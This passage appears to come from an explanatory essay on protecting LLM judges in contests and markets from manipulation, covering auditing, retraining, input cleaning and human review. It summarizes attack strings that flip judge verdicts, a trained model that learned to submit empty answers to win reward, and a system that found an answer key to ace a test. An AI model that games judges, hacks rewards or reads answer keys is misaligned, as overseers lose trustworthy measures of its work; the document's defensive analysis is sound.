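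AI companies already have arrangements somewhat like this. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that developers sometimes give outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute more access than ordinary users get, but that this access varies and can be too limited to find some faults. Companies hold back mainly because they fear leaks, and even the size of a model's files can be sensitive. Evaluators may not want to show a company their tests. A sealed machine could help with both problems, since auditors could run tests on the judge without taking a copy.

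Entrants then have to trust the auditors. An auditor paid by the operator may not check very carefully, and somebody could sell an auditor's copy of the judge. Having several auditors makes it harder for the operator to capture all of them, but also makes a leak more likely.

Auditors can also check whether the operator has shared other copies of the judge, which no proof or attestation covers. A proof shows only that the official judge gave the official verdict, so it remains valid even if an employee lets a friend practice on another copy. The designers of the sealed-box prototype similarly say that a check can show that an agreed process is running, but not that nothing else is going on. They suggest regular inspections by auditors with wide access.

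### Publishing the judge after it retires

Some judges need to stay secret only until the last entry is in. The operator can publish a commitment to the judge before entries open and release all of its files after its final verdict. Anyone can then replay every verdict, read the prompt and run altered cases, but nobody can use what they find to win that contest. In a summary of *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll notes that oversight after the fact is already the norm in law and policy.

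For a single contest, the delay might be a few days. The operator should publish the files before paying the prizes, so that a successful complaint can still change the result. A judge that screens job applications every day may stay in use for years, and an applicant who has to wait until it is retired to check a rejection has little to gain from checking. The operator could shorten the wait by replacing the judge every few months, but it would have to test each new one for accuracy.

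A commitment also can't force the operator to publish. If the files are published, it proves that they are the originals, but an operator with something to hide may claim to have lost them. To prevent this, the operator could encrypt the files, give them to an outside party at the start and split the key among several others.

| Design | Who can check | What they learn | When | What an attacker still has |
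|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Anyone | That the committed judge gave this verdict | With the verdict | Public tricks, similar open models and past verdicts |
| Secret judge in sealed hardware | Anyone who trusts the chip maker and the setup | The same, plus the results of any agreed tests | With the verdict | The same, plus any faults in the hardware or setup |
| Open model in sealed hardware | The parties who signed the plan | The model and the plan, but not each other's data | Before and after the run | A full copy to search, unless a filter or random choice interferes |
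| Auditors with a private copy | The auditors | Everything about the judge | At any time | Public tricks, similar models and possibly a leaked copy |
| Publication after retirement | Anyone | Everything about the judge | After the last verdict | Public tricks, similar models and the operator's retired judges |

### Altered cases and the next judge

While the judge is secret, a rejected entrant can't change the name on their essay and see whether the verdict changes; they can only ask the operator or an auditor to run that test. A proof or attestation would show that the answer came from the real judge, but a cheat could also learn something from every answer. If 500 entrants could each request ten altered cases before the deadline, they would have 5,000 chances between them to test the judge.

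In a contest, the operator can wait until entries close before answering requests to run altered cases, since the results can no longer help anybody win. The operator can also publish the judge once it is retired, so that people can run the cases themselves. When a judge is in continuous use, entries never close, so auditors would have to run the altered cases and publish only overall results, such as how often changing a name flipped a verdict. An applicant would learn whether the judge is usually fair to people like them, but not whether it was fair in their own case.

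Publishing a retired judge also gives cheats something to practice on. Inputs that fool it may fool its successor too, especially if the operator reuses the model with a new prompt or moves to a larger one from the same family. An operator who runs a contest every year should therefore assume that every entrant can use last year's judge as a stand-in for the new one. Before committing to a new judge, the operator can look for changes that flip the old judge's verdicts and try them on the new one.

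## Strengthening a published judge and limiting the harm of a wrong verdict

Before publishing a new judge, an operator can run the same search for flips that entrants would run, then train the judge to reject what the search finds. Li, Wu and Liu tried this on three of the judges they had attacked. Their full search took 30 to 40 minutes per judge and question set on one A100 chip, so an operator can run it on every judge it considers.

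### Training on the attacks

For each judge, Li, Wu and Liu prepared 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in casual wording, which the judge should accept. Without examples to accept, it might learn to reject everything. The other half were attack strings on their own, ordinary wrong answers, and plausible solutions with an attack string inside, which the judge should reject. They trained a small set of extra weights on these examples and left the original model unchanged.

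Each judge was then tested with strings from other model families, which the training had not included. The share of wrong answers that Qwen3-30B accepted with at least one of these strings fell from 98.3% to 0.4%. For Omni-Judge, a Llama model, training on randomly chosen strings stopped those strings from working, but the rate for unfamiliar strings went from 30.4% to 32.3%.

Two of the nine kinds of string made up 87% of the 265 strings in the training set, and several kinds had only two strings each. On one question set, 99% of the remaining flips came from strings that imitated the heading "Reference Answer", which the judge had hardly seen in training. When the nine kinds got equal weight in training, the rate for unfamiliar strings fell to 10.0%. A second search then found 3,954 new strings. For 12.3% of wrong answers, at least one of these strings worked, compared with 31% for the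 version trained on randomly chosen strings.

Training can also make a judge worse. After training on ten strings spread over all nine kinds, Omni-Judge's rate fell to 4.0%. After training on the ten strings that had worked most often, it rose to 98.2%, and with 50 strings, 41 of them from two kinds, it rose to 99.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact numbers could differ in another run. An operator who retrains a judge and tests it only on the strings used in training could publish a judge far weaker than the original without noticing.

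Qwen3-30B's rate also rose with the new strings, from 0.4% to 10.3%. Part of that rise may come from the larger number of strings, since only one has to succeed, but an entrant can collect thousands of strings too.

Li, Wu and Liu also searched directly for strings that fool the retrained judges, which is closer to what an entrant would do. None of 50 candidates worked on Omni-Judge and none of 807 worked on Qwen3-30B. On the third judge, 18 of 685 worked, mostly by inserting a fake reference answer. Someone with $50,000 at stake would try many more candidates and other methods. All of these tests also replaced the whole answer with the string, so they don't show how well training protects against a full essay with a few altered sentences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that attackers who adapted to each of 12 published defenses for language models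 got past most of them more than 90% of the time, so a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that a judge is secure.

### Retraining and reinforcement learning

In an earlier experiment, a small model was rewarded whenever Qwen3-30B accepted its answer, and it learned to submit empty answers. Li, Wu and Liu repeated the experiment with the retrained judge, using ten random seeds on each of two sets of mathematics problems. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000.

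| | Original judge | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs, harder set | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Collapsed runs, easier set | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average wrong answers accepted per run, harder set | 655 | 42 |
| Empty answers accepted, all 20 runs | 11,594 | 74 |

The drop in empty answers is encouraging. The attack strings used in training were not empty, so the judge had apparently learned something more general than a list of forbidden strings. The small model also learned more mathematics, with 19.0% of its answers on the harder set correct during training, up from 15.4%.

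This is still a mild test. The small model had half a billion weights and found exploits only by chance, whereas an entrant looks for them deliberately. A model with 7 billion weights solved more of the problems and exploited the original judge less. An entrant whose work is too weak to win honestly has more reason to cheat.

### Cleaning the input

An operator can also strip suspicious text before the judge reads it. How much this helps depends on the judge's weakness. Omni-Judge was mostly vulnerable to markers from the chat format, which no honest entry needs. Qwen3-30B was also vulnerable to ordinary text such as "Okay,", which a program can't remove without damaging honest entries. This is why, after Li, Wu and Liu filtered their strings, the success rate was only 1.4% on Omni-Judge but 94.5% on Qwen3-30B.

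Those figures describe which strings work, and they overstate what cleaning would achieve, because the filter removed strings with words like "yes" and "no", which an operator couldn't ban from essays. When Li, Wu and Liu cleaned the inputs to Qwen3-30B by stripping markers and tidying the spacing, the success rate was 97%, against 96% without cleaning. They didn't report the same test on Omni-Judge, where cleaning should help more.

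Heavier cleaning of the submitted text stops more attacks but also disrupts the judge's normal scoring. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* tested several methods on translations, where attacks succeeded about 60% of the time without a defense. Re-tokenization, which breaks words into unusual pieces, cut that to 16.8% but preserved only 29.7% of the judge's normal scoring. Putting markers around the submitted text preserved 93% of normal scoring but didn't lower the attack success rate. Screening for manipulation with a second model cut attack success to 27.3% but also blocked a third of harmless inputs. A contest could use such a screen only if people read the entries it blocked.

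### Leaving less to the judge

Since neither training nor cleaning removes every flip, the operator can also limit what the judge decides. Some companies already restrict the form of the judge's answer. TypeSafe's model Jev returns only a probability, an option or a score, and instructions hidden in its input get the result the attacker wants in only 1.8% of cases. But *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) found that Jev can still be persuaded. Comments written by a language model to argue for the wrong decision, without adding any facts, flipped 75 of 216 correct decisions (34.7%). In one case, two comments described the phrase "best enjoyed by frat boys", from a sarcastic review, as praise, and Jev changed its rating of the review from negative to neutral.

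Restricting the input works better. Wang and colleagues propose running the judge without outsiders' comments and keeping that verdict. This necessarily blocked all 75 attacks, because the attacker's text no longer affected the result. The method only works if the software can identify who wrote each part of the input and the operator can do without the ignored part. It can't be used for an essay contest, for example, because the entrant wrote all the text being judged.

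Other contests could use a form with fixed fields, since an entrant can reword almost nothing in a field that accepts only a number. If the prize is for a faster sorting program, the form can ask for the code and the measured running time, and the judge doesn't need to see a cover letter.

An operator can also write the standard to leave less room for argument. The most effective comments in the Jev study reinterpreted the test the judge was supposed to apply. Confirmed attacks succeeded on 59.7% of questions that called for an overall judgment of a long story, but on only 17.6% of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Where the subject allows, an operator should therefore replace "Is this a strong proposal?" with several narrow questions and explicit thresholds.

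Ordinary code can answer some of those narrow questions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied programs that compare a mathematical answer with the known one. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but the programs also rejected about 14% of correct answers, because fixed rules may not match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". Letting a language model review the rejections recovers some of these correct answers, but it also lets a cheat persuade the model to accept a wrong answer that the code had rejected.

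Choosing the most accurate model for that review can make the review easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues found that some models fine-tuned to check answers more accurately were easier to exploit than ordinary ones when another model trained against them. Those models were fine-tuned on ordinary labeled answers, whereas Li, Wu and Liu's fine-tuning included attacks.

One way to limit the damage is to let the model decide only where a wrong acceptance would do little harm. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a system that looks for security flaws in programs. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and a language model normally decides the rest. When the system is used to train another model, it leaves out the language model because false approvals would reward insecure code. A contest with a $50,000 prize has a similar reason for caution, so people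 should decide the cases that code can't.

Wahi made rejections by fixed code checks final in a system that automatically rewrote another model's instructions. An AI judge could only veto changes that had passed those checks. Over about 50 rounds, the checks rejected or reversed 13 changes, three of which would have told the model to read files or run commands.

### Requiring evidence before the judge can overrule

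For questions that code can't answer, the operator can require evidence before the judge overrules a default answer. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) tested such a rule in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, using factual questions with four candidate answers each. The default was the most common answer. The judge's choice could replace it only if that choice appeared word for word in the retrieved documents and the default did not. If neither appeared, a separately worked-out answer could replace the default, but only if it appeared in the documents.

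On 30 questions, the judge alone picked the right answer three times, and the most common answer was right six times. With the rule, the same judge and candidates produced eight right answers. The rule kept the most common answer on 22 questions and changed it on the other eight, never replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

Larger tests showed smaller gains. On 300 factual questions, the rule got 17.3% right, compared with 15.7% for the judge alone and 15.3% for choosing the most common answer. On 500 arithmetic questions, where the rule required a checked calculation instead of a document, the figures were 58.2%, 56.8% and 55.8%. The improvements over the judge alone are small enough to be due to chance. The scores are low partly because a small model wrote the candidate answers.

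Nobody attacked the rule in these tests. It would protect a contest only if the evidence came from sources the entrant couldn't write to. If the entrant's own essay counted as a document, they could include the right words in it. The rule suits a prediction market better. The market's operator could bar the judge from contradicting what most of the named sources report unless an archived page supports the other outcome. A bettor could still plant that page, but would also have to get it into an accepted source and keep the majority's answer out of the evidence.

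### Repairing a pinned judge

Pinning stops the operator from changing the judge to suit itself, but it also prevents repairs. If an operator pins a judge for a year and somebody finds a flip in the second week, the flip keeps working for the remaining 50 weeks. In a contest that pays every month, one cheater could win twelve times and collect $600,000.

Pinning each judge for three months would limit that cheat to three prizes, or $150,000. But the operator would have to search and test a new judge every quarter, and honest entrants would have to get used to it. Short terms also don't help with flips that carry over to the next judge. If the operator only rewords the prompt, the new judge may be no more accurate. Wahi rewrote a code-quality judge's instructions four times, and its agreement with the reference scores never rose above the original 46.3%. Requiring the judge to give its reasons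 before its score raised agreement to 51.9%.

An emergency replacement can end a judge's term as soon as someone reports a serious flip. But the operator could also use it to remove a judge that is about to accept an unwelcome entry. To prevent this, the operator could choose a reserve judge at the start, publish a commitment to it and keep its files secret until the switch. The rules would also define a public test that triggers the switch, so that the operator cannot choose the timing.

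A single flip shouldn't be enough to trigger the switch to the reserve judge. Anyone who searches long enough will probably find one, and an entrant whom the current judge rejects has a good reason to search. The test could require that one piece of wording flip at least 5% of a fixed sample of rejected entries, which anyone with the files could rerun. It would miss flips that work on only one entry, though one is enough to win a prize. The rules also have to specify which judge decides entries already submitted. Using the reserve judge stops people from profiting from the flip, but honest entrants lose the benefit of having checked their work against the first judge.

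Before pinning the judge, while retraining is still possible, the operator can publish a trial version and pay a bounty to anyone who reports a flip. The closest evidence comes from a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 people. Participants found 265 successful attacks on one defense and 178 on another, although a standard set of known attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time. They were attacking AI assistants rather than judges, but their results show that many people with an incentive can find attacks that a fixed test misses.

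The bounty has to be worth more to the finder than keeping the flip secret for the contest. Suppose someone finds a flip during the trial and thinks there is a 30% chance that nobody else will report it and retraining won't remove it before the contest. Keeping it secret is then worth about $15,000, so a $1,000 bounty won't persuade them to report it. Paying $15,000 for every string would soon cost more than the prize. The operator could reserve the full amount for new kinds of flip, since Omni-Judge's 265 strings fell into nine kinds. After retraining, the operator would need to run the search again, because the retraining may have created new flips.

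Bounties are the most useful of these measures for a single short contest, because there is little time to replace anything once entries open. The operator of a judge in use all year also needs short terms and a replacement rule, because the trial will miss some flips.

### The attacker's sum

Whether a remaining flip is worth using depends on more than the judge. A cheat's expected gain is

$$\text{gain} = sV - C - cP$$

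Here s is the chance that the cheat gets paid, V is the prize, C is the cost of the search, c is the chance of getting caught, and P is the penalty. In the $50,000 contest with a published judge and no other checks, a search might cost $50 and succeed 99% of the time, and nobody would be looking for cheats:

$$0.99 \times 50{,}000 - 50 - 0 = 49{,}450$$

Now suppose that people read every accepted entry before the operator pays, and that they turn away 80% of the undeserving ones. That reduces s to about 0.2. If they can also prove manipulation half the time, and the penalty is $50,000, the cheat loses money on average:

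$$0.2 \times 50{,}000 - 50 - 0.5 \times 50{,}000 = -15{,}050$$

The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions:

| Contest | s | V | C | c | P | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published judge, no other checks | 0.99 | $50,000 | $50 | 0 | none | $49,450 |
| Search costs 100 times as much | 0.99 | $50,000 | $5,000 | 0 | none | $44,500 |
| 500 winners share one prize | 0.99 | $100 | $50 | 0 | none | $49 |
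| Human review, no penalty | 0.2 | $50,000 | $50 | 0 | none | $9,950 |
| Human review, $1,000 penalty | 0.2 | $50,000 | $50 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $9,450 |
| Human review, $50,000 penalty | 0.2 | $50,000 | $50 | 0.5 | $50,000 | −$15,050 |

Making the search more expensive barely matters when the prize is this large. Retraining the judge is worthwhile mainly if it makes some searches fail altogether, which lowers s.

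**Human review** lowers s and can catch cheats, but it deters them only if the operator can collect a penalty. Someone who enters under a false name won't pay $50,000. The operator could take a deposit from every entrant, but few honest people could afford a large one. With a $1,000 deposit as the only penalty, the prize would have to fall to $2,750 to make cheating unprofitable.

Human review takes little work if people read only the entries the judge accepts, perhaps 20 out of 500. But nobody can replay a human decision, so an operator could save $50,000 by finding a reviewer willing to reject a good entry. Reviewers should therefore be independent and publish reasons that refer to the written standard. Reviewing only entries where the judge's verdict seems uncertain is less effective. In the Jev study by Wang and colleagues, this would have stopped 64% of the known attacks, but also sent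 26% of correct decisions to people. The check reduced the success of an attack adapted to it by only 38%.

The published judge can help reviewers catch cheats, which raises c. Reviewers can delete a phrase that has nothing to do with an entry's merits and run the judge again. If the verdict changes, the entrant may have added the phrase to sway the judge. This isn't proof, because a small change can also flip the verdict on an honest entry near the threshold. Wahi describes another method, planting test cases that no honest system can pass. One system scored 47 out of 47 on a set with such a case because it had found the answer key. Without access to the key, it scored 68.1%. A contest with many questions could include a few such cases, as long as cheats couldn't recognize them.

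**Payout caps** lower V, and they limit the operator's loss even when they don't deter anyone. If 500 cheats use the same trick and all winners share a single prize, the operator owes $50,000 instead of $25 million, and each cheat gets $100. But an honest winner also gets only $100, and a cheat who keeps the trick secret and wins alone still gets the full $50,000.

**Appeals** can change s in either direction. An appeal against an acceptance can stop the payment. In a market, the bettors who are about to lose have a reason to file one. In a contest that pays every winner in full, only the operator has a reason to appeal. If the winners share the prize, each of them gains by exposing a cheat.

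Appeals against rejections can help cheats. If a cheat has a 20% chance of getting paid and an appeal adds a second, independent 20% chance, the total rises to 36%. People hearing an appeal should therefore reread the original entry and not accept a new version. A public record of failed appeals adds little protection if cheats can test their attempts in private first. If a vote settles the appeal, the threshold for overturning the judge has to allow for crafted entries as well as ordinary mistakes.

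A large penalty also puts honest entrants at risk. If reviewers wrongly accuse one honest entrant in a hundred, a $50,000 penalty costs honest entrants an average of $500 each, five times the entry fee. The operator can reduce that risk by demanding stronger proof, but more cheats will then escape. With this penalty and s at 0.2, cheating loses money as long as reviewers catch more than about 20% of cheats, so reviewers could drop the weaker half of their cases and still deter cheating.
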